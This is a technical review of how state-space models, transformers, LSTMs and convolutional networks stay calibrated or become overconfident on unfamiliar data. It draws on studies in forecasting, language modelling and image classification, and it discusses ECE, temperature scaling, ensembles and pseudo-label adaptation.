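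Mamba-ProbTSF failed on Brownian motion, a random walk that adds fresh noise at every step. The correct forecast keeps the mean at the last observed value and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau}$ after $\tau$ steps. Neither version of the variance network learned this, and the variance of $z_\tau$ reached 4 or more. A variance of 4 means that errors are typically twice as large as predicted.

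A problem with training seems the more likely reason that the state-space model didn't learn the correct $\sqrt{\tau}$. Pessoa and colleagues argue instead that state-space models assume a deterministic hidden process and so can't represent noise that accumulates. But a state-space layer can represent the ideal filter for the sequences that Zhang and Xing studied, and a random walk is a special case of those. The correct $\sqrt{\tau}$ also doesn't depend on the input, and the fully connected network, which has no state, failed to learn it too.

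When S-Mamba is the variance network, the paper describes the predicted uncertainty on the electricity dataset as far too large, but it reports a variance of $z_\tau$ about ten times too high, which normally means the uncertainty is too small. Both could be true if the predicted ranges were much too wide for most forecasts and much too narrow for a few.

All of these tests used held-out series from the same datasets as the training series, so they measure calibration on familiar kinds of data. Coverage could be quite different for traffic in a new city.

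### Shifted dynamical systems

Mamba's predictions can stay accurate under larger shifts. *State-space models are accurate and efficient neural operators for dynamical systems* (Hu, Ahmadi Daryakenari and colleagues, 2024) compares Mamba with eleven other models at predicting how physical systems respond to an external force. In one set of tests, the models were trained on a steady sine-wave force and tested on one that faded over time. Mamba was among the three most accurate models on five of six systems. On the easier of two versions of the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, its relative error was 0.6%, compared with 1.4% for an ordinary transformer. However, the researchers chose each model's size using data with the fading force, so the test was less strict than one with a force not used in development.

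In another test, the models learned to predict a pendulum's motion over one unit of time and then had to predict it over two, three and four. Mamba had the lowest error at every length, although its error grew with time. Mamba also stayed accurate on the pendulum when the test forces were smoother than the training forces, but every model got worse when the test forces were rougher.

These models were small, with about 10,000 parameters in the pendulum tests, and they trained on squared error and output no uncertainty. The results therefore concern error, not confidence, and the model with the lower error isn't necessarily the less overconfident one. The pendulum results for two of the other models illustrate this:

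| Model | Error over 1 unit of time | Error over 2 units | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.083% | 9.2% | 111-fold |
| Transformer | 2.2% | 92% | 42-fold |

The GRU was ten times as accurate as the transformer on the longer interval. But if each model had kept reporting the uncertainty that was right for the training interval, the GRU would have understated its error by a factor of 111 and the transformer by a factor of 42.

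## Language models: Mamba, hybrids and transformers on unfamiliar text

A limited literature search found no study that compares the calibration of pretrained state-space and transformer language models of similar size on unfamiliar text. The search didn't separately cover RWKV (another recurrent language model), Falcon Mamba or the hybrid Jamba, so such a comparison may exist. The closest evidence is an older study of uncertainty in LSTMs and newer work that includes Mamba but measures log loss or accuracy rather than calibration.

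### LSTMs and fine-tuned transformers

Early results favoured transformers. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa on three language tasks. Both models were calibrated on familiar data, and their calibration error on unfamiliar data was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines.

Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, complicated this picture. They compared LSTMs with fine-tuned BERT models in three languages, and varied the amount of training data:

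| Language and task | Training sentences | Unfamiliar test text |
|---|---|---|
| English, the intent behind a voice command | 10,000 to 15,000 | Commands that fit none of the known intents |
| Danish, names in news text | 1,000 to 4,000 | Tweets |
| Finnish, parts of speech | 5,000 to 10,000 | Hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |

One of their measures, Kendall's τ, shows whether a model is less certain about the words on which its loss is higher. It is the share of word pairs that the uncertainty ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A τ of 0.5 means 75% of pairs are in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. The table gives τ for the largest training sets, using whichever uncertainty score worked best for each model. Variational BERT averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and DDU BERT also measures how typical the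 network's internal features are.

| Model | Danish news | Danish tweets | Finnish, familiar | Finnish, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Ensemble of LSTMs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Variational BERT | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DDU BERT | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

On Danish tweets, the LSTMs' uncertainty stayed about as useful as it was on news, while the BERT models' uncertainty became less than half as useful. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTMs give more reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar text. However, the Danish test set had only 109 tweets, and the Finnish results support the conclusion less well because DDU BERT stayed ahead of the LSTMs there.

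The BERT models were generally less certain on tweets than on news. Their uncertainty separated the two with an AUC of 0.86, while the plain LSTM's AUC was 0.50, which is chance. So a model can become less certain on unfamiliar text in general, yet its uncertainty can still be a poor guide to which of its predictions are wrong.

Kendall's τ also depends only on rankings, so a model that is overconfident on every word could still score well. The most usable measure of calibration is a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. On Danish tweets it was 0.10 for the plain LSTM and 0.21 for DDU BERT, and on unfamiliar Finnish text it was 0.38 for both. Like ECE, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

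The datasets were too small to train a transformer from scratch, so the BERT models had been pretrained on large amounts of text, while the LSTMs had no pretraining. More fine-tuning data tended to make the BERT models' uncertainty on unfamiliar text worse. Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning makes the models lose features that would have indicated uncertainty. If so, the Danish gap comes from pretraining and fine-tuning rather than from attention.

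### Log loss after training on the same text

*When to Think Fast and Slow?* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. Zheng and Shani trained eight architectures from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All models of a given size used the same tokeniser and amount of text (30.7 billion tokens for the largest). The table shows perplexity on the training text and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story passage. The hybrid replaces two or three of the Mamba-2 layers with attention.

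| Nominal size | Text | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million | FineWeb-Edu | 31.96 | 32.47 | 30.69 |
| 180 million | LAMBADA | 402.6 | 352.3 | 398.9 |
| 440 million | FineWeb-Edu | 19.92 | 19.78 | 19.11 |
| 440 million | LAMBADA | 74.1 | 74.2 | 69.3 |
| 1.5 billion | FineWeb-Edu | 13.41 | 13.32 | 12.97 |
| 1.5 billion | LAMBADA | 25.9 | 26.8 | 25.3 |

At the largest size, Mamba-2's loss is 0.01 bits per token lower than the transformer's on web pages and 0.05 bits higher on LAMBADA. At the smallest size, its loss is higher on web pages and lower on LAMBADA. Mamba-2 also has 17% more parameters than the transformer at the largest size, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from gaps this small.

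Two models with the same log loss can differ greatly in confidence. Suppose both lose 3.7 bits per token, but the first model's predictive entropy averages 3.4 bits and the second's averages 4.0. The first is then overconfident on average and the second is underconfident. Zheng and Shani don't report the entropy of the models' final predictions, so their results can't show whether the models differ in this way.

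### Attention that switches on when entropy is high

The main purpose of their paper is a hybrid called AMOR, short for Adaptive Metacognitive Output Router, which uses entropy to decide when attention is worth its cost. It consists of a complete recurrent model, such as Mamba-2, followed by three attention blocks. Before each block, the model turns its current internal state into a trial prediction $p_t$ over the $V$ = 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, then divides the entropy of that prediction by its largest possible value:

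$$h_t = \frac{H(p_t)}{\log_2 V}.$$

This is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a uniform one. The block applies attention only if

$$h_t > \mu + 0.2\,\sigma.$$

During training, $\mu$ moves 1% of the way towards the median entropy of the current batch at every step, and $\sigma$ does the same for the standard deviation. Both stay fixed after training, so the threshold doesn't adapt to new text. If the entropies followed a normal distribution, 42% of positions would exceed the threshold; in training, about 40% did. When the gate is closed, the block leaves the prediction unchanged but still stores the token's key and value, so later tokens can attend to it.

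The entropy in this rule is that of a trial prediction, not the model's confidence in the ordinary sense. In the largest Mamba-2 version, its median was about 0.934, or 15.8 bits, which is the entropy of a uniform choice among about 59,000 tokens. The model's final log loss was only 3.7 bits, so the trial prediction must be far flatter than the final one. This is probably because log loss is computed only on the final output, and a last normalisation step can sharpen the scores before then. The gate therefore picks out positions that are uncertain relative to others. Zheng and Shani leave open whether calibrating this entropy would improve the gate.

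AMOR improved accuracy. Over four training runs at the smallest model size, AMOR with a Mamba-2 backbone averaged 35.8% on eight common-sense tests, while Mamba-2 alone and the transformer both averaged 34.9%. The gains in retrieval were larger. The table shows accuracy at the largest size, with inputs of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Average of six retrieval tasks | Finding a number hidden in essays |
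|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 31.3% | 100% |
| Mamba-2 | 22.2% | 38.4% |
| Hybrid with three ordinary attention layers | 34.0% | 100% |
| AMOR with Mamba-2 | 27.1% | 99.6% |

In the hidden-number test, the gate must have opened in nearly every case where attention was needed. That suggests the recurrent part was usually uncertain when it had lost the number, although it was trained together with the attention part and so may differ from Mamba-2 on its own. On the six retrieval tasks, AMOR made up only about 40% of the gap between Mamba-2 and the ordinary hybrid. The remaining gap could be due to confident mistakes that left the gate closed, or to all the attention being at the end of the network.

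The evidence that entropy is the right trigger for attention is weaker than the headline results. Replacing the gate with an untrained random one cut the average on three retrieval tasks from 30.4% to 9.8%, about as low as removing attention. But Zheng and Shani didn't make the random gate open as often as the original. At the middle model size, a version with attention always on averaged 38.9% on the common-sense tests, the same as a gated version with the same layout.

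The gate's behaviour on unfamiliar text bears more directly on overconfidence. The models had trained only on educational web pages, and the researchers recorded how often the gate opened on other kinds of text:

| Text | Gate open, 3,000 tokens | Gate open, 20,000 tokens | Perplexity, 3,000 tokens | Perplexity, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 38% | 37% | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Old books (PG-19) | 64% | 65% | 38.2 | 37.7 |
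| Python code (CodeParrot) | 99% | 97% | 89.2 | 627 |

Entropy rose on books and rose further on code, as did the loss. A recurrent language model can therefore become less certain on unfamiliar text, but this doesn't show that it becomes uncertain enough to avoid overconfidence.

Long code is worrying because the loss rose by 2.8 bits per token between 3,000 and 20,000 tokens while the gate opened slightly less often. The opening rate is a crude signal of uncertainty because the gate was already open almost everywhere, and the two measurements used different samples of code. But if the entropy of the final predictions also failed to rise, the model would be badly overconfident on long code. The cause may be the attention blocks rather than the recurrent part, since they use rotary position encoding and were trained on at most 3,072 tokens. A gate that approximates the entropy with less compute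 lowered the perplexity on long code from 627 to 422 with the same model weights, which fits this explanation.

AMOR can't correct a mistake that the recurrent model makes with low entropy. In one of the paper's examples, the gate stays closed at "Paris" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower because the word is so predictable. Suppose the text had said many pages earlier that the tower was the replica in Las Vegas. If the recurrent state had lost that detail, the model would confidently predict "Paris" without attending to the earlier text. Zheng and Shani acknowledge that a confident error can leave the gate closed, but they don't test how often this happens, which one could do by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy at the positions where the gate stayed closed.

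### Similar scores from different mechanisms

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang and colleagues compared three transformers, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two hybrids (Hymba and Zamba2), each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks in the 33 datasets included recalling facts, such as a country's capital, and classifying short texts, for example as hate speech. Prompts contained up to 32 examples, some with wrong labels.

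The most relevant test flipped the labels, consistently replacing each correct answer with a wrong one in both the examples and the test, so that "hate" might become "non-hate". The resulting rule contradicts what the models learned in pretraining. All seven models did better with flipped examples than with none, and the transformers improved most as the number of examples grew. Mamba-2 and Zamba2, which had gained little from ordinary examples on the classification tasks, also learned the flipped rule to some extent.

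Wang and colleagues looked inside the models using *function vectors*, the average output of one part of a layer, called a head, over many prompts for the same task. If adding that vector to a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task, the head carries information about which task to do. On factual recall, this worked for the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids. In the hybrids, the effect came mostly from the attention layers. Adding the vectors did little for Mamba-2, although disabling the same heads hurt it about as much as it hurt the others. The researchers suggest that Mamba-2's heads are smaller, so each holds less information about the task.

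A method that corrected a transformer's confidence by adjusting function vectors might therefore fail on Mamba-2. But different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so these results don't imply that the families differ in confidence. They also don't show that a hybrid's attention layers control its confidence, because the experiments measured only accuracy.

Researchers could still recover the models' confidence, because the experiment chose each answer by comparing scores for the first token of every option. On flipped labels, they could use those scores to tell whether a model gave the old label a probability of, say, 60% or 95%.

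A model can also give a wrong answer while still holding useful evidence that its output layer doesn't use well. In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the answer to retrieval tasks from each layer of a model. In both families, the classifiers were more accurate on middle layers than on the last layer. With about 2,000 tokens of context, last-layer accuracy was 61% for Pythia and 53% for GPT-Neo, both transformers, against 42% for Mamba and 38% for Mamba-2. A confident error in Mamba therefore need not come from its fixed-size state.

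### Other causes of a calibration gap

If a study found that Mamba was more overconfident than Llama on unfamiliar questions, architecture would be only one of several possible explanations.

Training data is the most obvious alternative explanation, because it determines what counts as unfamiliar. Python code, for example, is unfamiliar to a model trained only on educational web pages but not to one trained on code. Wang and colleagues note that they couldn't control pretraining data. Transformers trained differently can also vary widely in calibration. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023) found in *LitCab* that GPT-family models were better calibrated than the much larger LLaMA, Llama 2 and Vicuna.

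That result also shows that model size does not reliably predict calibration across model families. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that larger models within a family were usually better calibrated at question answering. *LitCab* found the same for short answers but not always for long ones.

Fine-tuning can improve or worsen calibration. It reduced ECE in the 2020 question-answering study, but *LitCab* reports that fine-tuning on narrow data, such as conversations, may make calibration worse. When Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy barely improved. Two otherwise identical models could therefore differ in calibration just because one was fine-tuned for longer.

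Log loss and ECE are both harder to compare between models that use different tokenisers. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens and has a log loss of 3.6 bits per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log loss of 4.4 bits per token. The second model has a higher perplexity (21 against 12) but predicts the whole text slightly better, because its total loss is lower (880 bits against 900). Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this problem. ECE has no equally simple fix. If a model is overconfident by 20 points on the first token of every word and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its signed gap is 20 points when each word is one token and 10 points when each word is two.

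The answer format can matter even more. Suppose a model assigns 6% probability to "yes" and 2% to "no", with the rest on words that aren't valid answers. Its confidence in "yes" is 6% using the raw probability, but 75% counting only the two valid options. A model trained on more multiple-choice questions will put more probability on the valid options, so the choice of formula could change which model appears more overconfident.

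The models that Hoang and colleagues used would make a good starting point for a fairer test. Pythia, GPT-Neo, Mamba and Mamba-2 all come in versions with about 2.7 billion parameters, trained on the same public collection of text, the Pile. Researchers could run them without retraining on kinds of text that are rare in the Pile and compare each model's log loss per byte with its predictive entropy per byte. If loss exceeded entropy by more in the two Mamba models than in Pythia and GPT-Neo, that would be the first direct evidence that pretrained state-space language models are more overconfident.

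## Image classifiers: calibration across architectures under shift

Some of the largest studies of calibration under shift use image classifiers, but most compare transformers with convolutional networks and include no state-space models. Both kinds of network can be overconfident on altered images, and training can matter as much as architecture. These studies test input shifts, in which the images become blurred, cloudy or drawn but the classes stay the same, so the results are only indirect evidence about unseen tasks.

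A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 rows of 14 patches, and attention can compare any two of them directly. VMamba, a state-space model for images, must process patches in some order. If it only went row by row, a patch in this grid would come 14 steps after the one directly above it. VMamba therefore scans the image four times (along rows, along columns, and both in reverse) and merges the outputs.

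### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer in 2021

Earlier work had suggested that larger, more accurate image classifiers were worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, checked this on 180 models from 16 families. Nearly all had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the tests included four shifted versions:

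- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure.
- ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage at five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, got wrong.

Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were among the best-calibrated models on ordinary images. Their ECE also rose more slowly than other families' as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe. MLP-Mixer uses fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention, so attention can't be the only explanation.

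To compare families fairly, the researchers also applied *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw class scores $z_k$ by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, while the predicted class stays the same. One chooses $T$ to minimise log loss on held-out examples.

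Minderer and colleagues then tested whether pretraining explained the differences. They compared versions of BiT, a family of convolutional networks, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small BiT was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three dataset sizes. Longer pretraining made a larger BiT more accurate but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The researchers conclude that architecture has a major influence on calibration, but their test varied the amount of pretraining, not the method.

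The number of bins also affected whether more accurate BiT models had higher or lower ECE. The main results use 100 bins, so their ECE values aren't directly comparable with those from studies that use 15.

### Newer models that start out underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in newer models. They tested six models on ImageNet and 97 shifted datasets derived from it. In the table, ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k both refer to essentially the same larger collection of about 14 million images.

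| Model | Main operation | Extra pretraining | ECE on ImageNet-V2 compared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | None | Higher |
| Swin | Attention | None | Higher |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention | ImageNet-21k | Higher |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolution | ImageNet-22k | Lower |
| BEiT-B/16 | Attention | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches | Lower |
| EVA-S/14 | Attention | ImageNet-22k, filling in hidden patches | Lower |

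The increases ranged from 0.016 to 0.051 and the decreases from 0.022 to 0.037. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. In reliability diagrams, the three newer models tended to be underconfident on these photographs.

This underconfidence helps explain why their calibration improved under shift. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%, a signed gap of −0.09. A shift that lowered accuracy by 15 points and confidence by 10 would shrink the gap to −0.04, so ECE would improve even though the model had become more confident relative to its accuracy. The same shift would widen an older model's gap from +0.02 to +0.07.

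Minderer and colleagues had described this effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is about 90%, so a network that is always right and fits its targets perfectly is underconfident. Minderer and colleagues consider such a model biased towards one level of shift rather than better calibrated in general.

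Part of the improvement in the newer models seems real, though. Hekler and colleagues found that shift moved the newer models less towards overconfidence than the older ones. On severely shifted images, some newer models became slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt stayed underconfident. After recalibration on ordinary photographs, the newer models also had lower ECE than the older ones under severe shifts.

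The training method is a plausible cause of the split between the models. The table doesn't support a simple explanation based on attention, because ConvNeXt behaved like BEiT despite its different architecture, and BEiT-B/16 behaved differently from ViT-B/16, which has nearly the same architecture. The amount of extra data doesn't explain the split either, because ViT had about as much as the newer models.

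Results on medical images support this. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four datasets, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. When they damaged the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including the newer ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the newer models' robustness in earlier results to training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data. Architecture still mattered, since the two convolutional networks were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four medical datasets. But the experiments didn't vary architecture and training separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

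### VMamba on altered images

The study by Hekler and colleagues includes no state-space models, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compares VMamba and the hybrid MambaVision with ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt. Its appendix includes ECE and reliability diagrams for ImageNet and shifted versions of it, so the calibration evidence on images does cover state-space models.

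The paper's main findings are about accuracy. In one test, the researchers blanked out randomly chosen patches. The table shows the results for the largest version of each model with half the patches missing.

| Model | Intact images | Half missing, 16 × 16 patches | Half missing, 8 × 8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 98.0% | 90.9% | 58.3% |
| MambaVision (hybrid) | 97.6% | 78.9% | 34.7% |
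| ViT | 97.5% | 89.2% | 40.0% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 93.3% | 88.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 88.8% | 58.1% |

In these results, Swin was ahead of VMamba whenever any patches were missing, although Malik and colleagues describe the state-space models as the most robust overall in the patch-removal tests. The two transformers differed by 48 points in the last column, with VMamba between them, so a comparison of VMamba with a single transformer would depend heavily on which transformer the researchers chose.

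VMamba's lead over transformers was smaller in larger models. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that the smallest VMamba led comparable transformers by nearly 6 points on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. The mid-sized version led a Swin transformer by 5.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 0.1 on ImageNet-A. The largest versions ranged from slightly worse than the best transformers of their size to about 1 point better.

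### Adapting VMamba with its own predictions

*DGMamba* (2024) reports that VMamba and Vision Mamba, a related model, lose performance on unfamiliar kinds of images. Dastani, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, suggest that the recurrent state accumulates features specific to one kind of image and carries them through the scan. Their method, presented at the NeurIPS conference, continues to train VMamba on the unlabelled test images:

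1. Rearrange the four scans in different orders, run the model with each order, and keep the $K$ orders with the lowest predictive entropy.
2. For each order, treat the model's most likely class as the correct label (a *pseudo-label*) and update only the state-space parameters to make that label more likely.
3. Average the $K$ resulting sets of parameters, and make predictions with the usual scan order.

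The method processes the images in batches of 128 and keeps its updates from one batch to the next.

Dastani and colleagues argue that changing the order of the scans stops a damaged patch from always entering the state at the same step. But every order contains the same four scans, so the patch still occupies the same four positions. Reordering can instead change which part of the layer handles which scan. This could still produce useful variation, though not for the reason they give.

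On CIFAR10-C, a set of small damaged images in ten classes, VMamba was 65.9% accurate without adaptation. The best of five existing adaptation methods raised this to 66.8%. A simplified version of TRUST, which updates the state-space parameters but does not average over several scan orders, reached 74.2%. Much of the benefit on this dataset therefore came from the choice of parameters to update, not the scan orders. Dastani and colleagues report that the full method beat existing ones on seven benchmarks.

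Training on pseudo-labels can make a model overconfident. The loss for one image is $-\log_2 q(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the class to which the model already assigns the highest probability. If the model gives a wrong class 60%, the loss is 0.74 bits. Raising that probability to 90% cuts the loss to 0.15 bits, although the answer is still wrong. On images with Gaussian noise, the unadapted VMamba was right 46.8% of the time, so about 53% of its pseudo-labels would have been wrong at the start.

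Accuracy can still improve because all the images share the same parameters, so updates based on correct labels can change the answers on other images. But choosing the lowest-entropy orders also favours confidence, whether or not it is justified, and mistakes can build up because the weights never return to their original values. If accuracy rises from 66% to 74% while mean confidence rises from 75% to 90%, the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) grows from +0.09 to +0.16.

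TRUST averages parameters, which isn't guaranteed to lower mean confidence the way averaging predictions over row orders in tables is. Recording the signed gap before and after adaptation would test for the risk of overconfidence. Other methods that reward low entropy carry a similar risk in transformers, so it isn't specific to state-space models.

### Why temperature scaling fails on shifted images

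Temperature scaling is safer because it never changes the predicted class, but it can only correct the kind of error present in the data used to choose $T$. ConvNeXt and EVA are both underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on these photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-C by 0.018 at the second-highest severity and by 0.034 at the highest. Raising a model's confidence on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset part of the overconfidence caused by the shift.

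Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested temperature scaling and two alternatives on satellite and aerial images. They trained only a small output layer, or *head*, on top of each of 16 image encoders, none of which was a state-space model. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The researchers added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives ECE at the middle level, averaged over four datasets.

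| Pretraining | Clean | Cloud | Cloud after temperature scaling | Sensor noise | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

This study also reports the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy), which was positive for almost every model and grew as the damage got worse. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, but confidence didn't fall nearly as far.

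The researchers chose $T$ using 400 clean images from each dataset, where calibration was already good. A ten-class example shows why a $T$ chosen this way can't fix calibration on cloudy images. If the top score is 4 higher than each of the other nine, the model's confidence is 86%. If the model is right 86% of the time on clean images, the best $T$ is 1, which changes nothing. If the scores stay the same on cloudy images but the model is right only 34% of the time, a $T$ of about 2.6 is needed to match confidence to accuracy. No single temperature suits both sets, because that $T$ would also lower confidence to 34% on clean images, where accuracy is 86%.

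The encoders also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. Under medium cloud, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite model, but raised it by 0.069 for a small Swin transformer. Without temperature scaling, the Swin had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.28 for ViT-B/16 and 0.27 for ResNet-50. All three had trained on labelled photographs, and the two attention models, Swin and ViT, differed far more from each other than ViT did from ResNet, the convolutional network.

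Pretraining seems to matter too. The group pretrained on satellite and aerial images had higher average ECE at every severity of every kind of damage. Two ViT-L encoders, one from each group, also differed, with ECEs of 0.33 and 0.21 under medium cloud. But their training methods differed as well as their training images, and Lehmann and colleagues caution that the groups also differ in architecture and size.

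### Ensembles and Gaussian-process heads

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, so its confidence falls when their predictions differ. Lehmann and colleagues trained five heads on each encoder. Under medium cloud, this lowered ECE by an average of only 0.024, from about 0.33. A small benefit is expected because all five heads receive the same features. If cloud makes the encoder's features for a forest resemble those for a lake, all five can make the same mistake. For Prithvi, the ensemble reduced ECE under medium cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

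They also tried a Gaussian-process head, which averages predictions over a distribution of functions that fit the training data instead of using one fixed set of output weights. Under severe cloud, it roughly halved ECE with similar accuracy, but on clean images it raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.108. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lower confidence on all images, which helps most when accuracy is poor.

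Users could still discard the least reliable predictions if confidence ranked them well. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by dropping the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as the damage increased, and for a few encoders the remaining predictions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

A possible reason is that some encoders' representations barely change when images are damaged. The researchers compared representations of clean and damaged images with a similarity score that equals 1 when their overall geometry is the same. The score averaged about 0.82 for the satellite and aerial encoders and 0.61 for those trained on photographs. The satellite and aerial encoders also made more errors with over 90% confidence on images whose representations had moved more than the median (14% of test images, against 6%). A head can't respond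 to damage that doesn't change the features, just as a state-space model can't respond to evidence missing from its state. However, this link is only a correlation. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, scored 0.79 but had the smallest share of these confident errors, about 3%.
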